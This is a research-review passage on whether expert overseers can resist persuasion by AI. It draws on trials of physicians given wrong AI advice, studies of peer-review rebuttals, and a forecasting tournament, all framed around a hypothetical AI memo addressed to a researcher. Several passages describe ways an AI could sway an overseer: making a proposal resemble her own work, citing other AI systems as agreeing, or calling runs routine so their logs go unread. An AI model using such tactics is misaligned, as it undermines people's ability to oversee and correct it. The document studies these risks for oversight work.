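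A machine-learning researcher also knows how language models work, which might help even when she is unsure of the facts. Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Train Yourself as an LLM* with 274 people who met an AI that asked for a charity donation, tried to get money for no stated reason or recommended a hotel. Neither self-rated expertise in AI nor education predicted who gave in. But a short tutorial in which people played the part of a language model being trained reduced the odds of giving in by 42%, compared with a video about the history of AI.

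The tutorial's effect is only just significant (p = .045), and the tutorial seems to have lowered compliance with the charity's request as well as the suspicious one, making people more resistant in general rather than better at telling the two apart. The amounts paid are a little more encouraging. Among those who paid, people who had taken the tutorial gave more to the charity and less to the AI that stated no reason, though Fan and colleagues report these only as averages. A researcher who trains models would learn nothing from the tutorial's facts, but a reminder to apply them might still help her.

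### Arguing back

Knowledge helps people counter an argument only if they use it to argue back. Tomaino found that people argue back less when they think they are talking to an AI, which is a problem for both accounts of how knowledge helps. In those studies, a language model wrote all the replies and argued against each participant's initial opinion. The conditions differed only in whether participants thought they were talking to an AI, so better arguments can't explain why those who thought so were persuaded more.

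In pilot studies, people said that an AI could not really hold an opinion, or that its position was fixed in advance. Participants in Jones and colleagues' experiments also seemed less inclined to object to an AI than to a human. They openly disagreed with the AI in 29% of conversations and with the human in 39%, but they asked the AI probing questions more often. The human advisers took part in just one of the four experiments and made worse arguments, so this comparison is only suggestive.

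However, people who argue back less are not necessarily thinking less. According to the elaboration likelihood model, changes of mind that involve little thought should fade faster. In Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up, AI's effects did not fade faster than those of human persuaders. About 14% of AI's original effect remained, compared with about 5% for humans.

### Why these ratings can't stand in for professional expertise

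The people in these samples differed little in knowledge. Most of Jones and colleagues' participants were psychology students, and hardly any considered themselves advanced in physics or logic. A null result among them doesn't show whether ten years of professional work in a subject would make people harder to persuade.

Self-ratings are also a weak measure of what people know. In Jones and colleagues' data, people who rated themselves one unit higher were only about 2 percentage points more accurate. People may rate themselves highly because they know a lot, because they are confident by temperament, or because their friends know even less. If the ratings partly measure confidence, they could be linked to resistance even if knowledge doesn't make people harder to persuade. Rahman and colleagues, who ran the stock experiment, call for future studies to measure financial expertise objectively.

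Besides facts, a researcher knows which mistakes are common in her field, what a suspicious graph looks like and which result would settle a dispute. An experiment that gives people a few minutes to choose between two answers makes little use of this knowledge, so it could understate how well she would do in practice.

These experiments could overstate how much knowing the subject protects people from persuasion. Their arguments suited an audience with ordinary knowledge, while a capable AI would write for a specialist. The relevant comparison is between laypeople reading arguments that are hard for them to judge and experts reading arguments that are hard for experts to judge. An investor's success in seeing through a simple case for a drug company is weak evidence of how well a machine-learning researcher would judge an argument with sixty references on her own subject.

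A more useful experiment would give working professionals problems from their own field, along with advice that is sometimes wrong, and count how often they switch from a correct answer to an incorrect one. It would then identify experts by their training and practice rather than by self-rating. Medicine is well suited to this because physicians make many decisions that researchers can score.

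## Trials with physicians given wrong AI advice

Medical researchers have tested how doctors respond to AI advice that is sometimes wrong. The doctors' position is somewhat like an overseer's, since they have to make a decision while an AI system recommends one. But most of the trials are small, and most tested brief advice rather than a long argument.

### Planted errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports a summer 2025 trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on using language models and judging their output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ordinary medical references and ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half of the physicians got the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations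 for three of the six cases.

Physicians who saw the unaltered AI recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who saw recommendations with planted errors scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The adjusted difference for the physicians' first-choice diagnosis was 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6).

These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the errors did no harm on the other three, the loss on the affected cases was about twice as large, or 28 points for reasoning and 37 for the first-choice diagnosis. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to a summary by NEJM Clinician, so the loss was probably even larger among those who read the wrong advice.

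The trial can't show how often wrong advice led physicians to abandon a correct answer. The comparison group had correct advice, so a physician who ignored every planted error would still have lacked the help that the other group received. The scores also don't include a diagnosis made before the advice. Qazi and colleagues attribute the whole difference to automation bias, but the trial's design doesn't support that conclusion.

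Doctors and AI systems can also make the same mistake independently. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) describes an experiment in which physicians saw an AI's suggestions in some consultations but not in others. When a wrong suggestion was visible, the physician's first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). When it was hidden, the physician made the same mistake in 19 of 47 (40%). The difference could be due to chance (p = .09). Without the hidden condition, a researcher might have attributed all 29 errors to the AI.

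### Right answers lost and wrong answers corrected

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, avoided this problem by recording participants' answers before showing them the AI's. The 46 participants worked in dermatology in 21 countries, and 20 had at least ten years of experience after residency. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin disease. After each answer, they saw the answer from CORA, a system that searches medical guidelines and a textbook and cites the passages it used. They rated whether each passage supported CORA's answer, then kept or changed their own. CORA's wrong answers were its own mistakes, not errors planted by the researchers.

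Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and only one of the 46 physicians did worse with CORA. Over 736 decisions, physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. The counts suggest that a second look alone explains little of the gain, because none of the corrections came from the 44 decisions in which both the physician and CORA were wrong at first. But those questions were probably harder, and no group reconsidered its answers without CORA, so a second look might still explain some of it.

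Physicians switched in 110 of the 171 cases where they were wrong and CORA was right, a relative AI reliance of 64.3%. They kept their answer in 31 of the 48 cases where they were right and CORA was wrong, a relative self-reliance of 64.6%. They also gave up six right answers that CORA had agreed with. The table compares these physicians with laypeople and students from earlier experiments.

| Who decided | Switched when the AI was right | Switched when the AI was wrong | Difference |
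|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers judging hotel reviews (Schemmer and colleagues) | 29.6% | 28.1% | 1.5 points |
| People judging claims about COVID-19 after a consultancy (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues) | 74.7% | 50.7% | 24.0 points |
| Mostly psychology students, in their first conversation (Jones and colleagues) | 84% | 57% | 27 points |
| Physicians in dermatology (Chanda and colleagues) | 64.3% | 35.4% | 28.9 points |

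The last column is a rough measure of discernment. The physicians gave up right answers less often than the students did, but they also accepted fewer corrections, so their discernment was about the same. The comparison is loose because the questions differed in difficulty, and the students talked with an AI while the physicians read an AI's answer and a few passages. The physicians' figure for wrong advice is also based on only 48 cases.

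The physicians would have scored higher by always following CORA, which was right in 644 of the 736 cases (87.5%).

### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

Physicians' responses to wrong advice depended heavily on whether they thought the cited passages supported it. When they had first answered correctly and CORA was wrong, they kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if they judged that no passage supported CORA, but in only 8 of 23 if they judged that at least one did. Apparent support also helped them accept good advice. They adopted CORA's right answer in 93 of 121 cases when they saw support and in 17 of 50 when they did not.

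The numbers are small, so the 95% confidence interval for the 8 of 23 is wide, from 17% to 53%. Chanda and colleagues also did not assign supportive citations at random. Physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those who had already begun to doubt their own answers may have read the passages more generously, and the doubt would then explain both the rating and the switch. Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment to separate the effect of the citations from that of prior doubt, pairing right and wrong answers with passages that prove the answer, merely match the topic or contradict the answer.

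Physicians had good reason to pay attention to the citations, because CORA was right on 92.9% of questions where most raters saw support for its answer and on 65.8% of the others. But no passage can really show that a wrong answer is correct. The misleading passages may have discussed the right disease or drug without answering the question.

The researcher in the running case is less able than the physicians to use this signal. Chanda and colleagues excluded questions with more than five cited passages and counted a single supportive passage as support. The researcher's memo has sixty references, and at least one will almost certainly seem to support it. She will therefore rarely see an argument with no apparent support, the kind the physicians resisted best. It would be more useful to check whether any of the sixty shows that badly chosen test questions caused this particular decline.

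### When changing one's mind does more harm than good

The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study gained from changing their minds largely because CORA was usually right when it disagreed with them. In the 219 disagreements where exactly one side was right, the physician was right in only 48 (22%). An overseer who knows her field well and works with a weaker system might be right much more often.

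Let *q* be the share of such disputes in which the expert is right. If experts switch as often as these physicians did, 100 disputes produce:

- 100 × (1 − *q*) × 0.643 correct reversals
- 100 × *q* × 0.354 false reversals

The two are equal when *q* = 0.643 ÷ (0.643 + 0.354), or about 64%.

| Disputes in which the expert is right | Correct reversals per 100 | False reversals per 100 | Net change in right answers |
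|---|---|---|---|
| 22% (as in the trial) | 50 | 8 | +42 |
| 50% | 32 | 18 | +14 |
| 64% | 23 | 23 | 0 |
| 80% | 13 | 28 | −15 |
| 90% | 6 | 32 | −26 |

Above 64%, an expert who switches at these rates would do better never to change her mind. This threshold is uncertain, ranging from about 57% to 75% across the confidence interval for relative self-reliance. At the trial's rates, it is 54% for advice with a citation that seems supportive and 81% for advice without one.

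The value of *q* depends on the AI's accuracy as well as the expert's. Suppose each question has two possible answers, the expert is right 80% of the time, and she and the AI make mistakes independently. If the AI is right half the time, she is right in 80% of their disputes, so switching to its answer does more harm than good. If the AI is right 90% of the time, she is right in only 31% of their disputes, and switching helps on average.

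The overseer's switching rates would probably change too if she knew how good the AI was. Chanda and colleagues never told physicians whether CORA had been right, and the students in Jones and colleagues' study became more cautious with a bad adviser only if they got feedback. An overseer could therefore keep switching at a rate that suits a better system than the one she has. Her laboratory could estimate *q* by running a random sample of the disputed experiments, whatever she decided about them.

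The calculation also counts all mistakes as equally serious. If restarting a dead end wastes a week of computing time, but abandoning a sound detection method means losing that method for good, it might be worth accepting somewhat fewer right answers overall to avoid the second mistake.

### Differences by clinical experience

The best-known comparison of experience levels is *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that guides the patient's next steps. For each mammogram, they saw a grade supposedly suggested by an AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, points out that no such system existed, so the study measured how radiologists respond to advice they believe comes from an AI.

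Two newer studies also compared experience levels. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, had nine radiologists look for aneurysms (bulges in the brain's arteries) with and without an AI that sometimes marked healthy vessels. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 radiology residents written breast-imaging reports with a right or wrong estimate of cancer risk.

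| Study | Measure | Least experienced | Most experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | Correct grades, with right and then wrong advice | 79.7% → 19.8% | 82.3% → 45.5% |
| Kim and colleagues | Healthy vessels rated as certainly healthy, without AI and then with a false AI finding | 63.3% → 23.3% | 63.3% → 63.3% |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | Correct choice of next step, with a right and then a wrong risk estimate | 77.3% → 45.3% | 90.7% → 89.3% |

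Wrong advice affected more experienced readers less in all three studies, though the most experienced groups had only five, three and ten members. Experience alone can't explain the differences between the studies. Wrong advice barely affected Dusunceli Atman and colleagues' advanced group, who were residents in their fourth or fifth year. Dratsch and colleagues' most experienced radiologists averaged more than 15 years in practice, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), and wrong advice still cut their accuracy by 37 points.

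Some of the difference may come from how easy the error was to see. The wrong risk estimates were at least 33 percentage points away from the right ones and came with a written report of the findings. Advanced residents gave these estimates a median confidence score of 1 out of 5. Grading a mammogram requires more judgment, so a wrong grade may be harder to dismiss. This suggests that experience helps an overseer more with errors that conflict with something she can see than with mistaken interpretations of ambiguous results.

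Doctors can also be wrong to reject an AI's advice. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (2026), professors accepted the AI's diagnosis in 65.8% of the cases where it differed from their own, compared with 84.0% for senior residents and 79.7% for junior residents. But when professors rejected the AI's diagnosis, their final answer was right in only 11 of 26 cases.

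*Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (2025) found a similar problem in the diagnosis of Barrett's esophagus, a condition that can lead to cancer. Experts whose first answer was wrong were less likely than non-experts to correct it after receiving correct AI advice. In *Evaluation of large language models for diagnostic impression generation* (2026), senior radiologists changed 21.2% of their diagnoses after seeing a language model's, compared with 30.0% for juniors. Across both groups, 104 of the 128 changes were improvements, so changing less often was not obviously an advantage.

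These results partly fit the idea that knowledge helps people think of objections, since experienced doctors seem to resist right advice as well as wrong. These doctors may also have had fewer errors to correct, and neither the ear study nor the esophagus study gave them an argument to evaluate. Chanda and colleagues found that accuracy improved at every level of experience, but they did not report relative self-reliance by level.

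### Physicians and the public

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Duhaime and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to directly comparing experts with the public. The study tested 623 laypeople and 153 primary care physicians with an AI that diagnosed skin conditions and gave several kinds of explanation. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Xu's own department, Columbia DBMI, reports that explanations written by a language model raised laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong. Physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI was wrong.

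This is the best evidence so far that experts resist wrong AI advice better than laypeople, but the two groups had different tasks. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that laypeople decided whether a mole was cancerous, while physicians had to propose possible diagnoses. A layperson who follows wrong advice on a yes-or-no question is always wrong, but a physician who lists several possible diseases may be able to add the AI's wrong suggestion without removing the right one.

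Comparing the physicians with medical students avoids that difficulty. The students did the same task and deferred more to wrong advice. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, likewise found that misleading explanations lowered the accuracy of 111 novice medical students, while correct explanations did not significantly improve it. General education in a subject therefore seems to protect people from wrong advice less than practice in it does.

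Even the physicians deferred more to the AI when they saw its answer before forming their own, particularly when the answer came with a language model's explanation. The researcher in the running case formed her own judgment first, since she stopped the experiments before she read the memo. She may not do so for routine decisions if she first learns about each result from a report that already interprets it.

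Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, recommend that clinicians always record their own judgment before seeing the AI's. They also cite a trial in which the AI repeated all of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases when it answered after the clinician, compared with 3% when it answered first. An overseer who wants a second AI's opinion should therefore ask for it without revealing her own.

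Deciding first can also make advice less useful. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which diagnostic suggestions helped physicians who had not yet formed a hypothesis but did little for those who had.

### From advice to argument

Unlike a suggested grade for a mammogram, the researcher's memo gives reasons that she can test. Spitzer and colleagues' own experiment is the most useful evidence on this difference. They asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases, some without help and others with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. The output was either a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis.

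Radiologists who read GPT-4's step-by-step arguments were 12.2 points more accurate than those without help. When the argument led to a wrong diagnosis, they gave that same diagnosis 30.4% of the time. The rate was about the same when GPT-4 gave an answer with little explanation (25.0% or 30.6%, depending on whether the explanation was correct), and much higher for the first diagnosis on a list (63.3% or 80.0%). In this experiment, step-by-step arguments did not make wrong advice more persuasive, and they may have helped radiologists use correct advice. The results were similar for radiologists with more and less than 12 years of experience.

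However, GPT-4's step-by-step arguments were wrong in only four of the 20 cases, and the three kinds of output were sometimes wrong on different cases. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where all three outputs were right or all three were wrong, the advantage of step-by-step arguments was no longer significant. Xu and colleagues' physicians, by contrast, did best with a bare prediction. It therefore remains unclear whether explanations help experts catch an AI's mistakes.

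Expertise may help readers resist convincing but wrong explanations. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*, a radiology news article, describes a 2026 chest-imaging study in which expertise protected readers from incorrect suggestions more than confidence did. This agrees with Jones and colleagues' finding that confidence protected people mainly when they were right.

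None of these trials tested anything like a fifteen-page memo written to rebut the reader's own reasons. Spitzer and colleagues' step-by-step arguments averaged 189 words, and GPT-4 wrote them without knowing what the radiologist thought. A longer argument gives an expert more to check, but it can also include a rebuttal to the objection she was relying on. These trials can't show which effect would be larger.

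AI advice can also influence people without persuading them. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that radiologists' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, fell from 71% to 39% when an AI wrongly indicated that no cancer was present. Eye tracking showed that they looked at the cancers less often and for less time. Similarly, an overseer might never open the logs of a run that the AI's report describes as routine.

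### From test cases to real work

The doctors in most of these trials had not worked on the case before, and no patient depended on their answer, so they were probably easier to persuade than the researcher would be.

Clinical staff also adopt bad AI advice in real work. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,469 records from 16 Kenyan clinics where staff could ask ChatGPT-4o for advice. Reviewers found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 records and judged that staff had fully adopted them in 25 and partly adopted them in 42, or 58% in total. Across all the records, however, staff made no changes in response to the AI in 62%. The 58% may overstate how often a specialist would follow bad advice, because some staff may already have been planning what the AI recommended, and most were clinical officers,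 who diagnose and prescribe but are not physicians.

Being responsible for a decision can even push an expert towards advice she doesn't believe. Two of Kim and colleagues' nine radiologists said they would feel compelled to follow up an AI's finding for legal reasons, even if they doubted it. Similarly, the researcher might restart the experiments because she would look bad if she refused a written recommendation that later proved right.

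Time pressure probably made the physicians easier to mislead than a technical overseer would be. Chanda and colleagues' participants had an estimated 20 to 30 minutes for 16 questions, less than two minutes each, and were told not to consult other sources. With a day and access to the logs, they might have kept more of their correct answers. But Qazi and colleagues' physicians had an average of 12.5 minutes per case and could use other references, and the errors planted in the AI advice still lowered their scores.

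Extra time also helps less when there is nothing to look up. A dermatologist who doubts CORA can find the answer in a textbook, and over her career she will have learned the outcomes of many of her diagnoses. The researcher's question has no textbook answer yet. She may have made only a few dozen decisions about which lines of research to continue, and for many of the lines she stopped, nobody ran the experiment that would have shown whether she was right.

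## How researchers judge research arguments in their own field

Studies of how researchers judge arguments when they review papers, answer critics or choose what to work on next are closer to the running case than studies of voters or physicians, because they involve experts making decisions about research. But few of them test persuasion directly, and there appears to be no published experiment in which an AI tried to talk researchers out of a decision about their own work. The available evidence comes from related situations in which researchers rated an AI's ideas, graded its papers, looked for errors in a manuscript or read an author's reply to their criticism.

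### An AI that commented on reviewers' work

The closest experiment to the missing one was at ICLR 2025, a large machine-learning conference where about four researchers review and score each paper. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned half of about 45,000 reviews to receive private comments from a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The comments were requests to make vague criticisms specific, pointers to passages that might already answer a reviewer's question, and warnings about unprofessional remarks.

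Of the reviewers who received comments, 26.6% revised their review, compared with 9.4% of the control group. But in the weeks before authors could reply, 8.1% of reviewers with comments changed at least one score, compared with 7.5% of those without, and the average change in scores did not measurably differ between the groups.

So these experts took an AI's advice on how to word a criticism without changing their opinion of the paper, but the AI never tried to change it. It could not see the reviewers' scores, did not argue for a verdict, and did not respond if a reviewer disagreed. The experiment shows that many researchers will act on an AI's comments about their work, which is a precondition for persuasion, but it doesn't show how they would respond to an AI that argued for a different decision.

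### Scientists rating AI ideas about their own papers

Scientists in other fields have judged AI-generated research ideas. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, gave 26 language models the question and background of recent papers in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, but not the papers' hypotheses. The models proposed hypotheses, and 6,749 of the papers' authors each rated up to five of these hypotheses on novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and their own willingness to adopt them.

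Scientists preferred ideas that resembled their own. They rated such ideas as less novel but more feasible and more likely to be true. When they rated two ideas equally on all three qualities, they were still more willing to adopt the one more similar to their own. The estimates imply that if one of those two ideas was 0.2 closer to the scientist's own, on a similarity scale where 1 means identical, the scientist's willingness to adopt it would be about a quarter of a point higher out of nine.

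Part of this preference is probably good judgment. These authors had finished their studies and knew their results. Those whose data supported their hypothesis had good reason to think that a similar one was true. Some preference remained even among equally rated ideas, though, and knowing the results can't easily explain that part, which looks more like taste. That taste could still be sensible, since a familiar idea may suit the equipment and skills a laboratory already has.

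Highly cited scientists were less willing to adopt the AI's ideas, but they did not rate them as less novel, feasible or probable. If they had seen flaws that their junior colleagues missed, their quality ratings should have been lower too. Their reluctance therefore seems to reflect taste, or already having more ideas than they have time to pursue. The difference in willingness was also small, about 0.16 points between the least and the most cited scientists in a field.

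Nobody tested the ideas, so the ratings don't show whether the ones the scientists rejected were good or bad. But they do suggest how an AI could make a proposal more attractive to an overseer. In the running case, an AI system with a year of the researcher's notes could write the memo so that the corrected run looked like a natural extension of her earlier work. That similarity would give her no evidence about whether the test questions had caused the decline.

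Bao and colleagues also found that every model proposed null hypotheses, which predict no effect or no difference, less often than the human authors did. This matters for a researcher who has stopped an experiment because an effect was disappearing. If an AI system tends to predict effects, it will often argue that the effect is still there whether or not it is, so its memo is weaker evidence. But the tendency to propose effects may not carry over to interpreting results. In another 2026 experiment, AI agents gave up positive claims too readily.

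### Two AI papers graded by the people who posed the question

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that experiment. The researchers took one question from each of two NeurIPS submissions that had not yet been published, and gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. One question was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is given data unlike what it was built for. The agents had six days, $3,000 for model use and a separate budget for computing. An author of each original paper then graded the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would.

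Each author rejected the paper he graded, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, and both were confident in their verdicts. David Africa, who graded the personas paper, objected that the agent seemed to have picked its main test traits by hand and that its measure might be circular. Viet Nguyen, who graded the other, said the agent had made "a huge leap" when it tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they did not work, and concluded that no such signal would.

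The two experts praised the agents' literature reviews, found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early approaches, and called some minor findings interesting. This suggests that they could separate good parts from bad ones. However, the experiment included only two papers, both poor, so it can't show how often experts would wrongly reject a good one.

Poor writing helped alert reviewers to the papers' flaws. Africa found the prose "dense and heavily hedged", and Nguyen could not quickly tell what was important, even though Kirgis and colleagues had already asked the agents to make their papers easier to read. Pilot runs without extended reasoning had produced much worse writing. Since the prose improved when the model thought for longer, and will probably improve further with newer models, overseers can't count on bad writing to warn them. Better prose would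 not have fixed the hand-picked traits or the leap in the conclusion, but a reviewer would have had to find those flaws without that warning.

Other features of the experiment made rejection easier. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. They had spent months on the same questions and could compare the papers' answers with their own. The agents were not trying to mislead the reviewers and openly reported their own negative results. Neither paper argued against a decision the reviewer had made.

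Nguyen's objection is still useful for the running case, because the AI makes nearly the same objection to the researcher in its memo. She stopped work on the method after seeing an effect shrink under one set of test questions. An expert who can spot a hasty negative conclusion in an AI's paper may find it harder to accept that she has drawn one herself, and the AI could be right that the researcher has.

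### How many planted errors reviewers find

Kirgis and colleagues' reviewers had an unusual advantage because they had already worked on the question. Ordinary peer reviewers know the field but not the particular study, and researchers have tested how well they catch errors by planting some in a manuscript.

For *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers* (1998), Fiona Godlee and colleagues inserted eight weaknesses into a paper that the *BMJ*, a general medical journal, had accepted, and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two of the weaknesses. Neither hiding the authors' names from reviewers nor asking reviewers to sign their reports changed this average.

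A larger trial at the same journal produced a similar result. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, analysed reports from 607 reviewers on papers that each contained nine major errors. Reviewers reported an average of 2.58 errors (29%) in the first paper and 3.0 in the third. Some had attended a workshop or worked through a training package between those two papers, but this helped only slightly. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a meta-analysis, found no clear benefit from training across four trials, though the trials disagreed and the estimate was imprecise.

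Experience does not seem to make researchers much better at reviewing papers. *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers* (Callaham and Tercier, 2007) compared the training and experience of 306 reviewers with the marks editors gave 2,856 of their reviews. Academic rank and formal training in statistics did not predict higher marks. However, the marks reflected editors' opinions, and an editor who has missed an error can't mark a reviewer down for missing it too.

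These figures probably understate what reviewers notice, because a reviewer who has found one fatal flaw has little reason to list the other eight. Reviewers in the *BMJ* training trial spent only about two hours on a paper and could not inspect the data. The researcher in the running case has a day, the logs and a reason to look hard. But Godlee and Schroter's teams added obvious errors to their test papers, while the system that wrote her fifteen pages may have removed such errors.

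She could show the memo to three colleagues. If each had a 29% chance of catching a decisive flaw, independently of the others, at least one would catch it 64% of the time. The true figure is probably lower, because some errors are hard for everyone. In the 2008 analysis, reviewers noticed a biased method of assigning patients to treatments far more often than other errors, so all three colleagues could miss a less familiar kind of flaw.

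A second AI might help, but the evidence is mixed. *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025) reports that when researchers planted faults in a paper's logic, automatic reviewers' reports did not reliably reflect them. Those reviewers used models that are now old, including Llama 2 and Phi-4. In Kirgis and colleagues' experiment, the agents requested reviews from other AI systems, and these raised many of the same problems as the human experts did. But the reviews listed serious problems alongside many trivial ones, and the agents treated them all as about equally important. An overseer who asks an AI to criticize the memo may get a list that contains the decisive flaw, but she would still have to recognize it.

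### When authors argue back

Besides looking for errors, reviewers at many computer-science conferences can change their scores after authors reply to their reviews. These replies, called rebuttals, are much like the AI's memo because in both, an interested party answers an expert's stated reasons and asks for a different verdict.

ICLR publishes its reviews, but when a reviewer changes a score, it doesn't publish the original. Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues saved the scores from before and after the rebuttals for two years of the conference (*Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process*, 2025). The table also includes two earlier conferences from *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* (Liu, Jecmen and colleagues, 2023).

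| Conference | Reviews whose score changed |
|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2016 | 9.8% |
| ACL 2018 | 13% |
| ICLR 2024 | 18.7% |
| ICLR 2025 | 24.5% |

Most experts therefore kept their scores after reading arguments against those scores. Those who changed their scores nearly always raised them, as the authors wanted. At ICLR 2025, reviewers raised about 17 scores for each one they lowered. The most common change was from 5, just below the bar for acceptance, to 6, just above it. This is the smallest change that reverses a verdict, so even a small average shift can include reversed decisions.

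Many reviewers who kept their scores may have been inattentive rather than resistant. Kargaran and colleagues report how many reviewers in each group joined the discussion. Their figures imply that about 40% of ICLR 2025 reviewers who joined raised their score, compared with 6% of those who did not. Joining may not have caused the difference, since persuaded reviewers are more likely to write back and say so. Still, 40% is probably a better guide than 23% to how often experts are persuaded by an argument they engage with, and the researcher in the running case will have to engage with the one she faces.

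No one knows which of these score changes were correct, because there is no agreed answer on whether a paper deserved acceptance. Some evidence suggests that reviewers were discerning, since scores rose more often when authors supported a clarification with evidence and less often when they defended themselves in general terms. But the best predictors of a change were the reviewer's first score and the other reviewers' scores. Reviewers of the same paper moved closer together, and many changed their scores within an hour of seeing each other's reviews, too soon for most authors to have written a reply.

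In an experiment that Liu, Jecmen and colleagues cite, 47% of reviewers changed their scores after seeing scores from reviewers who did not exist, which supports the idea that other people's verdicts influence reviewers. A trial at another machine-learning conference, ICML, found no herding in reviewers' discussions, so the effect may depend on the setting. An overseer who reads a memo alone has no fellow reviewers to follow, but the memo could have a similar influence by reporting that three other AI systems had checked the analysis and agreed.

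*Paper Copilot* (2025), another analysis of the same conference, found that rebuttals changed reviewers' overall ratings more than their ratings of particular qualities. Some reviewers may have yielded on the overall rating without changing their view of the specifics. The difference may also arise because the ratings of particular qualities use a coarser scale, which is less likely to show a small improvement.

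### Whether reviewers stick to their first scores

Authors often complain that reviewers ignore good rebuttals. One possible reason is anchoring, the tendency to adjust too little from a first estimate. Rebuttal statistics can't show whether anchoring is the cause, because a reviewer who keeps a low score may have read a weak rebuttal.

Liu, Jecmen and colleagues designed an experiment in which the reply to reviewers was certain to be good. They recruited 108 researchers who had completed or were working on a PhD and had recently published in computer science or a related field, and asked them to review an invented paper whose main result was shown in an animated graph. The control group saw the working animation, which showed a clear improvement over the baseline, from 2.21 to 2.63 on a five-point scale. The other group saw a frozen frame that showed an improvement to only 2.23. After this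 second group had submitted their scores, the experimenters blamed a technical fault, showed them the working animation and let them revise their scores.

The frozen graph lowered reviewers' initial scores for the paper's evaluation, as intended. After the correction, their revised scores were indistinguishable from the control group's. A randomly chosen control score had about a 50% chance of being higher than a randomly chosen revised score, as expected if reviewers had corrected themselves completely.

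This is encouraging evidence that experts can correctly reverse a judgment, but it has limits. The frozen graph had only a modest effect on the overall score, with a 59% chance that a control score was higher (p = .058), so there was little initial error that could have persisted. With 108 people, some anchoring could also have gone undetected.

The correction was also unusually easy to accept. It was a plain fact about a graph, nobody had to admit a mistake, and the participants had no stake in the paper. Liu, Jecmen and colleagues designed the experiment so that reviewers would not hold an error against the authors, because that would have looked like anchoring. In the running case, the researcher can't accept the memo without admitting that three weeks of results had a flaw she should have seen. If the AI chose the test questions, she also has reason to trust its next choice less. The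 experiment suggests that a clear demonstration would change her mind, but it provides little evidence about whether fifteen pages of argument would.

### Forecasters who argued for months

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tested argument on questions where no such demonstration is possible. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 experts, many of them in AI, nuclear weapons, biology or climate, and 89 "superforecasters" (people with outstanding records in forecasting contests). Over several months, the participants estimated the chances of various catastrophes, explained their reasons, debated in teams and revised their estimates. The organizers offered prizes for both accuracy and persuasive explanations.

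Few people changed their minds much. At the end, the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. For extinction caused by AI, the median was 3% among specialists and 0.38% among superforecasters.

Experts may be easier to persuade than this result suggests. The persuaders were people, and in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments AI systems moved opinion more than champion debaters did. Participants may also have known the main arguments already, in which case they were right not to change their minds when they heard them again. And nobody could score their long-range forecasts, so they had little to lose by sticking to them.

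The firmness of the two groups' opinions doesn't show that either group was right. They discussed the same evidence for months and still differed by a factor of six, so they can't both be well calibrated. On the short-term questions settled by mid-2025, the groups were about equally accurate overall, but both had badly underestimated progress in AI, an error that months of argument had not corrected. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and AI specialists 8.6%, that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which happened that July.

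### Claims she can check and judgments she can't

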